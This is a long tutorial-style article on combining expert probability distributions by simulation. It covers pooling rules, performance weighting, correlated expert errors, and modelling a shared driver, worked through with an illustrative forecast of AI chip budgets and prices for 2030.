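# Combining expert probability distributions by simulation when they share a driver

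## Expert distributions, simulation and shared drivers

Many forecasts concern quantities with little relevant data, such as the price of a computer chip several years from now. In these cases, an analyst can use elicitation, which means asking an expert structured questions and turning the answers into a probability distribution. When a question has several parts, the analyst can ask the people who know each part best and then combine their distributions by random simulation. Food-safety regulators, climate scientists and health economists work this way, as do artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters estimating how much computing power developers will be able to afford.

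Two or more quantities in a forecast often depend on the same uncertain cause, which is called a driver. For example, strong demand for AI chips raises both the amount that companies spend on them and the price that sellers can charge. A simulation that ignores the driver and draws each quantity separately will pair values that would seldom occur together, and its results will have the wrong spread even if every expert has answered well.

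### From three percentiles to a distribution

Experts rarely describe a whole distribution. Analysts ask them for a few percentiles, usually three, as *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains. The expert thinks the quantity has one chance in ten of falling below the 10th percentile, an equal chance of falling above or below the 50th percentile, or median, and one chance in ten of exceeding the 90th. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is the 80% interval. Many studies use the 5th and 95th percentiles instead, which give a 90% interval.

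The three values must strictly increase, which can cause problems for an expert who thinks in whole numbers. Hanea and Nane give the hypothetical example of an expert who expects one of ten coral reefs to be diseased. The only lower count is zero, but giving zero as the 5th percentile implies a 5% chance that the number of diseased reefs is negative.

Three points leave most of the distribution open, so the analyst fits a curve to them. For prices, budgets and other quantities that cannot fall below zero but may turn out several times larger than expected, a common choice is the lognormal distribution. A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its natural logarithm has a normal, bell-shaped one. If σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm, then:

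90th percentile = median × e^(1.2816σ)

10th percentile = median ÷ e^(1.2816σ)

The constant 1.2816 is the distance, in standard deviations, from the centre of a normal curve to its 90th percentile. In a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median equals the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile. Rearranging the formulas gives σ = ln(90th percentile ÷ 10th percentile) ÷ 2.563.

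Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, specified several uncertain inputs this way. For the share of full-time work that each contributor put into a model, they chose a 90% interval of 5% to 80%. The median is 20%, four times the lower end and a quarter of the upper. A weakness of the lognormal shape is that a curve with those percentiles leaves nearly a 3% chance of a workload above 100%, unless the analyst cuts it off.

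An expert's three values may not have this proportion, and a lognormal curve has only two parameters, so it will generally miss at least one of them. Analysts usually use the closest curve by least squares, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). The software for the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), an elicitation protocol, fits several families of curve and compares the squared differences between the expert's probabilities and the fitted ones. In the worked example in *SHELF overview*, a normal curve fits one expert best and a heavy-tailed relative of the lognormal fits the other best, although any of the candidates would probably be adequate for both.

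Experts can choose a distribution other than the one that best fits their answers. In the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assessment *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides*, a normal distribution best fitted the panel's provisional answers, but the panel preferred a scaled beta distribution, which has fixed end points.

Any curve the analyst picks adds information that the expert did not supply and might not accept, as Hanea and Nane point out. They prefer a distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond the stated percentiles. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, defend a lognormal fit to experts' percentiles for the contribution of ice sheets to sea-level rise, but concede that they could have chosen other distributions. The choice matters less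 between the stated percentiles than in the tails, where the expert has said nothing.

### How Monte Carlo simulation works

Once each input has a distribution, the analyst needs the distribution of the result, which simple arithmetic on the inputs' percentiles will not provide. Suppose two quantities vary independently and have equally wide lognormal distributions. Their product exceeds the product of their 90th percentiles only about 3.5% of the time, not 10%, because both quantities are seldom high together.

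Monte Carlo simulation, which dates from the 1940s, replaces the algebra with repeated calculation. In each run, the computer draws one value for every uncertain input, puts the values through the formula and records the answer. After 10,000 runs, it sorts the answers from lowest to highest. The 1,000th is an estimate of the 10th percentile, and the 5,000th is an estimate of the median.

EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) presents simulation as the simplest way to compute the output distribution, and in some cases a spreadsheet is enough. It recommends simulation on the condition that the uncertainties about the inputs do not depend on one another. Where they might, it advises assessors to consult a specialist. Adding runs reduces the random noise in the output but does not correct for dependence between inputs.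 If the inputs are wrongly treated as independent, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong spread.

### Pooling and composition

"Combining expert distributions" can mean pooling or composition. Pooling merges several experts' distributions for the same quantity into one. For example, if five semiconductor analysts disagree about the price of a chip in 2030, a forecaster might take a weighted average of their distributions. Composition joins distributions for different quantities through a formula, such as budget divided by price. A budget forecast and a price forecast can't disagree about one true value, and averaging them would be meaningless. The two operations can be quickly distinguished by the units of the result, since pooling prices gives a price in dollars, while dividing a budget by a price gives a number of chips.

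Pooling and composition are easy to confuse because both turn several expert distributions into one, and a single project often needs both. Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018) reviewed 21 elicitations in health economics in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*. In one of them, geneticists judged the accuracy of a genetic test and cardiologists judged how the disease would progress. Pooling would combine the geneticists' answers with each other, while composition would feed both groups' answers into a model of the test's value.

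EFSA took both steps in *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, an assessment of pesticides that act on the thyroid. The agency already had a computer model of the safety margin between the residues people eat and the doses that cause harm, and it wanted to know how far the model's omissions might shift that margin. Specialists in exposure and in toxicology first worked alone, giving plausible bounds before a median and quartiles, which discourages people from clinging to a first guess. They then met and agreed on one distribution for the exposure uncertainties and another for the toxicological ones, in effect pooling their judgements by discussion. Finally, a simulation multiplied draws from these two distributions by draws from the model's output. EFSA considered this more reliable than a single overall judgement, which would have required each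 specialist to assess a field outside their own.

The simulation in the thyroid assessment treated its three distributions as independent, and the assessors acknowledged that this simplification added uncertainty. For each group of consumers, the simulation gave a probability that the safety margin was below 100. The experts then judged how that probability would change if it allowed for dependence between the exposure and toxicology uncertainties, among other things. Because this question was difficult, EFSA let them answer with a range of probabilities instead of a single figure.

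### Two sources of dependence

Two quantities are independent for an expert if learning about one would not change the expert's beliefs about the other, and dependent otherwise (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018, *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*). Dependence is therefore a property of a person's state of knowledge, and two well-informed people can differ about it.

One source of dependence is a real-world factor that affects more than one of the quantities being forecast. Chip demand is a plausible example, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a mechanism for it. A buyer of a few chips pays roughly the same for each, but when the whole world invests heavily in computing, the cost of each additional unit rises steeply because the semiconductor supply chain cannot adjust at once. Very large budgets are therefore likely to coincide with high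 prices, although a rapid expansion of supply could weaken the link.

The experts themselves are another source of dependence. They read the same reports, attend the same conferences and can share blind spots, so they may err in the same direction. Robert Winkler found in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) that the pooled distribution is quite sensitive to such dependence. Robert Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) analyses how a decision maker should treat overlapping opinions. Soares and colleagues add that one expert's answers to otherwise unrelated questions can also be linked, because some experts tend to give high values to every question.

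A forecaster has to handle these sources differently. Demand would still link budgets to prices even if every expert had perfect information about everything except demand, so that link belongs in the simulation. A misleading sales report links the experts' errors without linking actual budgets to prices. If five price analysts all relied on it, their five answers may be little more informative than one. If the budget panel also relied on it, both panels' estimates may be too high, and a model of demand would not necessarily capture the error. Recruiting experts from different specialties and countries helps somewhat, and several of the projects that Soares and colleagues reviewed did so.

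Dependence between quantities is handled less consistently. Only seven of the 21 elicitations in that review raised it, and three of those did nothing about it. Two restated their quantities so that they could treat them as independent given the others. The remaining two asked experts how their judgement of one quantity would change if they knew the value of another.

### The running example

Suppose that a forecaster wants to know how many AI chips a large developer will be able to buy in 2030. One panel, of people who follow corporate finance, gives a distribution for the developer's hardware budget. Another, of people who follow the semiconductor industry, gives a distribution for the price of a chip. Pooling within each panel is complete. The figures are illustrative:

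| Quantity in 2030 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Fitted σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware budget | $36 billion | $100 billion | $279 billion | 0.80 |
| Price of one chip | $18,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | 0.40 |

Both sets of percentiles fit a lognormal curve almost exactly, but the curves also imply figures that the panels never stated. The budget curve has a mean of about $138 billion, well above its median, and a 1% chance of a budget above $640 billion. A careful analyst would show the finance panel the $640 billion figure before using the curve.

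The example's scale is plausible. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) extrapolate past growth to a leading system in 2030 with two million chips and a hardware cost of $200 billion. That is $100,000 per chip, far above the example's price range, but the figure includes the system's other hardware and assumes much more powerful chips. The example's median price is close to *GATE*'s price for Nvidia's H100, the leading chip for AI training when *GATE* appeared.

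Dividing the median budget by the median price gives about 3.3 million chips. The spread around that figure is harder to estimate. If the forecaster draws budget and price independently, some runs will combine a budget of $279 billion with a price of $18,000, a spending boom in which chips are unusually cheap. Such runs should be rare if demand raises both budget and price.

Probability bounds analysis, a method that Benford and colleagues describe, avoids the question by allowing for every possible form of dependence. The developer can end up with fewer than 720,000 chips only if its budget is below $36 billion or the price is above $50,000 per chip. Each has a 10% chance, so the probability of getting so few chips is at most 20%. By similar reasoning, the probability of getting more than 15.5 million is also at most 20%. The forecaster can therefore be at least 60% sure that the number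 will be between 720,000 and 15.5 million, a range whose top is more than twenty times its bottom. A much narrower range requires a view about how budget and price move together.

The answer feeds into a larger calculation. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary steps of computer arithmetic, that go into training an AI model. A forecaster can build it up from its parts:

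training compute = (budget ÷ price) × FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

An H100 can perform around 10^15 FLOP per second, so 3.3 million of them running at full speed for a year would deliver about 10^29 FLOP. Real training achieves only part of the peak speed. Every term in the formula is uncertain, and errors in the same direction compound because the terms multiply. If three factors are each 50% too high, the result is more than three times the true value.

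Dependence can widen or narrow the range this formula produces. Pilz and colleagues attribute the growth in leading AI supercomputers' computing performance, about 2.5-fold a year, to 1.6-fold annual increases in both the number of chips and the performance per chip. A boom that raised both factors would widen the range for training compute, whereas a boom that raises both budgets and prices has partly offsetting effects on the number of chips.

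## Combining several experts on the same quantity

The running example started from one distribution for the developer's budget and one for the price of a chip. Each would combine the views of a panel of experts who disagree, and the forecaster's choice of pooling rule can nearly quadruple the variance of the result even when the experts' judgments stay the same.

### Three pooling rules

Suppose that n experts each give a distribution for the same quantity. Expert i's density, the curve whose height shows how likely each value is, is fᵢ(x), and Qᵢ(p) is the value at that expert's percentile p. The forecaster gives expert i a weight wᵢ, and the weights sum to one. Three common rules are:

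Linear pool: f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Logarithmic pool: f(x) = k × f₁(x)^w₁ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ

Quantile averaging: Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p)

The constant k scales the logarithmic pool so that its total probability is one.

The linear pool is the easiest to simulate. In each run, the computer picks an expert at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and draws from that expert's distribution. For quantile averaging, it picks a random percentile and averages the experts' values at that percentile. A logarithmic pool usually requires calculating the product of the densities first. If any expert gives a range of values zero probability, the pooled distribution does too.

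Suppose two analysts, A and B, forecast the price of a chip in 2030, and the forecaster weights them equally. Both give lognormal distributions with a σ of 0.3. A's is centred at +0.5 and B's at −0.5 on a natural log scale where zero is $30,000.

| Distribution | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Variance in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | $33,700 | $49,500 | $72,700 | 0.09 |
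| Analyst B | $12,400 | $18,200 | $26,700 | 0.09 |
| Linear pool | $14,100 | $30,000 | $63,700 | 0.34 |
| Logarithmic pool, or quantiles averaged in logs | $20,400 | $30,000 | $44,100 | 0.09 |

The linear pool's variance is the average of the analysts' own variances, 0.09, plus the variance of their centres around the midpoint, 0.5² = 0.25. The other two rules leave out the second term, so their pooled forecast is no wider than if A and B had agreed. These two rules give the same result here only because both curves are normal in logs and equally wide. Averaging the percentiles in dollars gives $23,000 to $49,700, which is just as narrow in proportion.

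Each analyst gives only an 8% chance to a price between $26,700 and $33,700, and the linear pool gives the same 8%. Averaging their quantiles raises it to 30%. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a starker example. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging their percentiles gives an interval from 5 to 6, which overlaps neither.

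### How much disagreement to keep

Linear pools can err in the other direction. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, showed that linearly pooling well-calibrated forecasts tends to give a distribution that is too wide, and Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, traced the excess width to disagreement among the forecasts. Suppose the experts' stated variances are right on average, and let D be the variance of their central estimates around the panel's mean. Averaging the central estimates cancels some of the experts' errors, so the mean squared error of the average is smaller than a typical expert's by D. The linear pool's variance is larger than a typical expert's by D, so it is too large by 2D on average.

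The argument assumes that experts judge their own uncertainty correctly. Analysts who regularly disagreed as much as A and B could not be judging it correctly, because subtracting a D of 0.25 from a variance of 0.09 would leave a negative mean squared error. Overconfidence is common. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts by experts in many fields and found that the true values were concentrated in the experts' very lowest and very highest percentiles. When experts' ranges are too narrow, the disagreement in a linear pool restores some of the missing uncertainty, though not necessarily the right amount.

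The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, puts monthly questions about AI to 339 experts from industry, academia and policy in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. For most numerical questions, panellists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to each panellist's answers and combined the curves in a linear pool. Across all such questions in the first three surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the pool's variance and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%. Among members of the public, own uncertainty accounted for only 37%, because their ranges were narrower relative to the differences between them.

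In one question, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert forecast was 18%, the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, and disagreement among the experts accounted for 47% of the variance. Such splits are approximate because variance depends heavily on the tails of the fitted curves. Murphy and colleagues also caution that the linear pool may not be the most accurate way to aggregate forecasts.

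### Drawing the expert once or afresh

Pooling formulas deal with one quantity at a time. When the same experts forecast several inputs to a simulation, the forecaster must also decide whether to pick one expert for each run and use that person's distributions for every input, or to pick an expert separately for each input.

Suppose that A and B each forecast two inputs that the model multiplies together, such as the number of chips and the performance per chip. On a log scale, where the product becomes a sum, A centres both inputs on +0.5, B centres both on −0.5, and every distribution has a standard deviation of 0.3.

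If the computer draws the analyst once per run, the sum is centred at +1 in half the runs and at −1 in the other half. Its variance around either centre is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The variance between the centres adds 1, for a total of 1.18.

If the computer draws an analyst separately for each input, A supplies both inputs in a quarter of the runs and B supplies both in another quarter. In the remaining half, one input comes from each analyst and their leanings cancel. Each input still has a variance of 0.34, but the two are now independent, so their sum has a variance of 0.68. After converting back from logs, the top of the 80% interval for the product is about 15 times the bottom when the computer draws one analyst for both inputs, and about 9 times when it draws separately for each. Both simulations give each input exactly the same distribution, so a forecaster who checked the inputs one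 at a time would not notice the difference.

Drawing one analyst for both inputs can widen or narrow the result. If the model divides one input by the other, each analyst's tendency to estimate high or low cancels out, and the variance is 0.18, compared with 0.68 when each input gets a fresh draw.

Drawing one expert for the whole run assumes that A and B hold rival views of the world and that one of those views applies throughout. That is reasonable if all of A's high numbers follow from one belief, for example that demand for AI will keep growing quickly. Drawing again for each input suits experts whose leanings on the two questions are unrelated. For cases in between, the computer can keep the first expert for the second input with probability r and otherwise draw again. The variance of the sum is then 0.68 + 0.5r.

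How much the choice matters depends on how much of the spread is disagreement. When a model adds two equally uncertain inputs, drawing once multiplies the variance by

1 + (disagreement's share of the variance × correlation between the experts' central estimates)

For A and B, the share is 0.25 ÷ 0.34, or 74%, and the correlation is one, so the variance rises by 74%. At the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's average share of 51%, the variance could rise by at most about half.

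The single draw is available only when the same people have answered both questions. In the running example, separate panels forecast the budget and the price, so nobody has given a pair of answers to keep together, and picking a particular finance specialist doesn't help the forecaster choose a semiconductor specialist. Both procedures then amount to one independent draw from each panel. The forecaster could match the high forecasters on one panel with the high forecasters on the other, but that would add an assumption about how budgets and prices move together, which would need its own justification.

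### The dispute over *Dissolving AI Risk*

*Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay from 2022, estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, using a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which six things must all happen. The probabilities for the six stages came from survey respondents, and the simulation sampled each stage independently, so a single run could combine the answers of six people. Readers objected to this sampling method. Multiplying the six probabilities in each run gave results with an arithmetic mean of about 9.6% and a geometric mean (an average taken in logs) of 1.6%.

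One reader imagined two respondents, one who gives a probability of 10% for each of six stages and one who gives 99% for each. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If the computer instead picks a respondent afresh at each stage, the average probability per stage is 54.5% and the average product is 2.6%. The reader argued that someone who gives lower answers at all six stages probably has a different outlook rather than six unrelated opinions. If the second respondent proved wrong about the first stage, a forecaster should put less weight on that person's answers to the other five.

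The author accepted that this was the essay's biggest limitation but doubted that the correlations were strong enough to change its conclusions. Respondents' answers were more correlated than chance would produce, and most of the correlation involved one stage, about how easy it is to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals. The author thought the method would still work with one or two stages removed. According to a check in the essay, correlation between some of the stages would change the exact estimates but not the general shape of the results. The reader found the correlations smaller than expected and then objected only to the assumption of complete independence.

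Another reader suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers together and comparing the results with the simulated ones. The author did this and got an arithmetic mean of 17.3%, compared with 9.6% in the simulation, and a geometric mean of 2.3%, compared with 1.6%. The author concluded that sampling the stages independently might be lowering the answer by about half, which seemed tolerable given that the uncertainty covered several orders of magnitude.

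However, the test does not isolate correlation. A geometric mean depends only on the average of the logs, and the average of a sum is the same whether or not its terms are correlated, so correlation cannot explain the gap between 1.6% and 2.3%. Skipped questions are a more likely cause, and may also explain part of the gap between the arithmetic means. The rest of that gap could still be important, because a linear pool of the respondents' overall probabilities is their arithmetic mean.

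The second reader also suggested choosing between the procedures according to why respondents' answers are correlated. Mixing answers from different people may usefully remove correlation that comes mainly from errors in their reasoning, but it destroys information if the correlation reflects how the stages are really connected.

### Weighting experts by past performance

A and B had equal weights, but a forecaster who has seen their earlier work might trust one more than the other. The Classical Model, which Roger Cooke introduced in the late 1980s, sets the weights of a linear pool by testing the experts. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each of typically about ten calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers or will learn them soon.

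For a perfectly calibrated expert, the true values should fall in the four ranges marked out by these percentiles in proportions of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If pⱼ are these expected proportions and sⱼ are the observed ones, the discrepancy is

I = s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ p₄)

To score an expert's statistical accuracy over n questions, the analyst compares 2nI with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. A second score, for informativeness, is higher for more concentrated distributions. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

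The accuracy score separates experts sharply. Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. The first expert's 90% intervals contain all ten true values, five on each side of the median, which gives a score of about 0.55. For the second expert, three true values fall below the intervals, three fall above them, and the other four fall inside, two on each side of the median. That gives a score of about 0.002. If the two experts were equally informative, the first would receive about 300 times the weight of the second.

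Cooke and colleagues tested this approach on 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They set the weights using about 80% of a study's questions and scored the pool on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower distributions, which were slightly less accurate. The average accuracy score on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights.

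The method is useful only if the differences between experts are not mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling each panel's answers among its members. Performance differed much more between experts in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so some experts were consistently better than others.

Cooke and colleagues also measured how far each method's central estimate fell from the truth. The typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.46 times as large as the error from taking the median of an equally weighted linear pool, and 1.65 times as large as the error from taking the median of a performance-weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling whole distributions rather than from the weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. Their medians averaged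 533, while the medians of both pools were close to the true count of 200.

These results support performance weights when the calibration questions resemble the question of interest. Such questions are harder to find for the price of a chip in 2030. An analyst who predicts next quarter's prices well may be no better than others at foreseeing a boom several years away.

### Errors that a whole panel shares

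Weights cannot remove an error that every expert makes. If n experts' errors have the same variance σ² and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

With a correlation of 0.5, five analysts provide only about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more analysts can never raise that figure above two.

Nane and Cooke's data suggest that shared errors are substantial. For each forecast, they recorded the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the true value fell. In a 2018 ice-sheet panel of 20 experts and 16 questions, differences between questions explained 55.3% of the variation in these percentiles, while differences between experts explained 1.75%. If the experts' errors had been unrelated, the questions would have explained only around 5%. On one question, the true value fell at about the 95th percentile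 or higher for 18 of the 20 experts. Experts could still differ persistently in skill, because those who err in the same direction on a question can differ in how wide they make their ranges.

Forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have missed in similar ways. In late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% on a test of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, although on a set of only 15 problems. The median expert also forecast a score of 75% by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. Models reached 94% by September 2026, as Benjamin Todd reported the following month in *AI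 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A linear pool would at least have kept the view of that 23% in its upper tail.

Modelling the dependence between experts has brought less improvement than these examples might suggest. In *Decoupled Copula Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Save (2025) used data from 47 expert panels to test a method that corrects each expert's biases and uses a copula to represent the dependence between experts. Correcting biases such as overconfidence and consistent overestimation improved the results, but modelling the dependence brought limited benefits. The experts' errors may still have been dependent, with too little data to estimate the dependence well. Save notes that studies of this kind usually have fewer than 15 test questions, while a panel of 20 experts has 190 pairs whose correlations a model might try to estimate.

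*A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* gives a similar explanation for why simple averages do well. Estimating each expert's skill and correlations from a short history introduces errors that can outweigh the benefit. The paper instead uses one common correlation for the whole panel, which did better than the alternatives on macroeconomic and experimental forecasts with little historical data.

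A broader model, in *Combining Forecasts from Multiple Experts for Multiple Variables*, covers several quantities at once. It is for single-number forecasts and divides each error into four parts, which in its simplest form can be written as:

error of expert i on quantity j = common error + error specific to expert i + error specific to quantity j + random noise

Using forecasts of the other quantities helps reduce the noise, and in some settings, though not all, the method outperformed the usual practice of combining each quantity's forecasts separately. Drawing one expert per simulation run and using that expert for every quantity preserves the expert-specific part of the error across quantities. The common error and the error specific to a quantity do not appear in the panel's disagreement, because they move everyone's answers together. A forecaster who wants to allow for a common error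 has to add it separately, drawing it once per run and applying it to every quantity it affects. The forecaster must judge its size from how far similar panels have missed in the past.

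## Simulating a driver that affects several quantities

A forecaster can treat a driver much like a common error, drawing it once per run and applying it to every quantity it affects. In the running example, the computer starts each run by drawing a level of demand for AI, then draws a budget and a chip price that are both plausible at that level. High budgets therefore usually come with high chip prices.

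### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Define the driver as something that people will be able to measure.
2. Ask each panel for conditional distributions, meaning what it would expect for its own quantity if the driver took each of several stated values.
3. Interpolate between those values, so that the computer has a conditional distribution for any value of the driver.
4. In each run, draw one value of the driver, and draw every quantity from its conditional distribution at that value.
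5. Put the draws through the formula and record the result, as in any Monte Carlo simulation.

"Demand for AI chips" is too vague to define the driver. Finance specialists might take it to mean dollars and semiconductor specialists units, so the two panels would have different scenarios in mind. Worldwide revenue from AI products in 2030 would work better, because anyone could check the figure in 2031. Total spending on AI chips would be a poor choice because it already includes the price and the developer's own budget.

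*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a project whose total cost depends on several activities. A manager who cannot say how the activities' costs move together can add an outside factor that influences them and whose uncertainty is easier to judge. According to the same review, analysts more often assess the dependence between the quantities directly.

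The extension method, which O'Hagan's *Welcome to SHELF v4* lists among the additions to the SHELF protocol, takes less time than asking experts for a full distribution at every value of the driver. Experts give a distribution for the driver, a full distribution for the quantity when the driver is at its median, and only a median for the quantity at several other driver values. Oakley's *R/extensionScripts.R* then shifts or stretches the quantity's full distribution to fit those medians.

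In an example supplied with the code, the driver has a median of 7. At that value, the quantity has a median of 9 and quartiles of 5.5 and 14. The expert also gives medians of 13 and 20 for driver values of 9.5 and 13.5. If a run draws a driver value of 10, the code interpolates between 13 and 20 on a log scale and gets a median of 13.7. Because 13.7 is 1.52 times 9, the code multiplies the whole distribution by 1.52, and the quartiles become 8.4 and 21.3.

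The stretching assumes that the expert's uncertainty, as a proportion, is the same at every value of the driver. An expert who finds booms harder to predict than slumps would have to give full distributions at several values. Another weakness is that when a draw falls outside the range the expert considered, the code extends the line through the last two points. A forecaster who asked only about the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of demand would rely on these extensions in a fifth of the runs, including all the most extreme ones.

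Conditional questions can also be hard to answer. In a known error called confusion of the inverse, an expert mixes up the chance of high prices given strong demand with the chance of strong demand given high prices. Werner and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants used a small simulation to learn how three causes affected an imaginary rock, then estimated the probabilities. Direct estimates of the conditional probabilities were the least accurate of the three types of answer tested. The most accurate were answers to questions about one cause being present while the others were absent.

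A pharmaceutical case is more encouraging. In *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*, Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues (2022) describe a workshop about an asthma drug. In one of the two methods used, experts judged one quantity while supposing they knew another. The experts' judgements, made before the pivotal trials finished, aligned well with the results. One workshop on one drug is little evidence of how accurate such judgements usually are.

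The number of conditional medians that experts must estimate grows quickly with the number of drivers. With five values per driver, one driver requires five medians and three require 125. This gives forecasters a practical reason to use only the one or two drivers that matter most.

### The assumption of conditional independence

Let x be the budget, y the price and d the level of demand. The procedure gives budget and price the joint density

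p(x, y) = ∫ p(x | d) p(y | d) p(d) dd

Here p(d) is the density of demand, and p(x | d) is the density of the budget given that demand is d. The integral averages over all levels of demand, giving more weight to the more likely ones. Drawing d first, and then x and y from their distributions given d, has the same effect.

Multiplying p(x | d) by p(y | d) requires budget and price to be independent once demand is known, so that seeing the price would tell the forecaster nothing more about the budget. This can fail, for instance if interest rates affect both quantities at any given level of demand. The forecaster then also has to model the remaining dependence.

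Sampling budget and price independently replaces the single integral with two:

p(x) p(y) = ∫ p(x | d) p(d) dd × ∫ p(y | d) p(d) dd

Sampling the budget and the price independently amounts to drawing demand separately for each. A single run can then combine a budget from a boom with a price from a slump. A program that accidentally redraws the driver for each quantity has the same fault. A plot of budget against price would reveal it, but checking each quantity separately would not.

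### Solving the chip example

Suppose the forecaster measures demand on a scale, D, where its distribution is standard normal. Zero is then median demand, and ±1.28 are the 10th and 90th percentiles. The two panels give these illustrative conditional medians:

| Demand | Median budget | Median price | Budget ÷ price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $46 billion | $20,400 | 2.27 million chips |
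| Median | $100 billion | $30,000 | 3.33 million chips |
| 90th percentile | $216 billion | $44,100 | 4.90 million chips |

On a natural log scale, the medians rise in a straight line with demand. The slope for the budget is ln(216 ÷ 46) ÷ 2.563, or about 0.6, and the slope for the price is about 0.3. These are the driver coefficients. An increase of one standard deviation in demand multiplies the median budget by e^0.6, or 1.82, and the median price by e^0.3, or 1.35. The model is therefore:

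ln(budget) = ln($100 billion) + 0.6D + U

ln(price) = ln($30,000) + 0.3D + V

U and V are normal variables that represent everything other than demand that affects the budget and the price. They are independent of D and of each other. The panels' original distributions had standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.4 in logs, which already include the effect of demand. Subtracting the variance due to demand leaves a variance of 0.8² − 0.6² = 0.28 for U and 0.4² − 0.3² = 0.07 for V.

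Suppose one run draws D = 1, a strong market. It then draws U half a standard deviation above zero and V one standard deviation below zero. The budget is $237 billion and the price is about $31,100, so the developer can buy 7.6 million chips. The price is low for such a strong market but still above the overall median. A budget above $279 billion with a price below $18,000 occurs about 4 times in 10,000 runs, compared with 100 times if the computer draws budget and price independently.

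The example is simple enough to solve without a simulation. Subtracting the price equation from the budget equation gives

ln(chips) = ln(3.33 million) + 0.3D + U − V

The variance is 0.3² + 0.28 + 0.07 = 0.44. Independent draws would give 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80.

| Method | Variance in logs | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.80 | 1.06 million | 3.33 million | 10.5 million |
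| Shared driver | 0.44 | 1.42 million | 3.33 million | 7.8 million |

The top of the 80% interval is about 10 times the bottom with independent draws and 5.5 times with the shared driver. The interval narrows because a boom raises the price along with the budget, which cancels half of the boom's effect on the number of chips. The median does not change, but the mean falls from 5.0 million to 4.2 million because the simulation produces fewer extremely high results.

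A forecaster can easily count uncertainty about demand twice by adding the driver to the panels' original distributions. If U and V keep standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.4, the variance for chips becomes 0.3² + 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.89, and the 80% interval runs from 1.0 million to 11.2 million. This interval is wider than the one from independent draws, whereas the correct interval is narrower. To catch this mistake, the forecaster can check that the simulated budgets and prices each still have the spread that the panels gave.

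The forecaster could get the same interval without a driver by giving log budget and log price a correlation of 0.56, which is 0.6 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.4). Lin (2014), in *Performing Bayesian Risk Aggregation using Discrete Approximation Algorithms with Graph Factorization*, argues for modelling causes explicitly, because a correlation leaves out what experts believe about how the quantities affect each other. In Lin's example, a fall in share prices causes a rise in implied volatility, the size of future price swings that option prices suggest, but a correlation between the two doesn't show which one affects the other.

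Explicit drivers also require fewer estimates and make forecasts easier to update. Ten quantities have 45 pairwise correlations, but relating them all to one driver takes only ten coefficients. If new data suggest stronger demand, the forecaster can change the distribution of demand, and every quantity that depends on it will shift in the appropriate direction. With correlations alone, the forecaster would have to ask each panel for a new distribution.

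### When a shared driver widens the result

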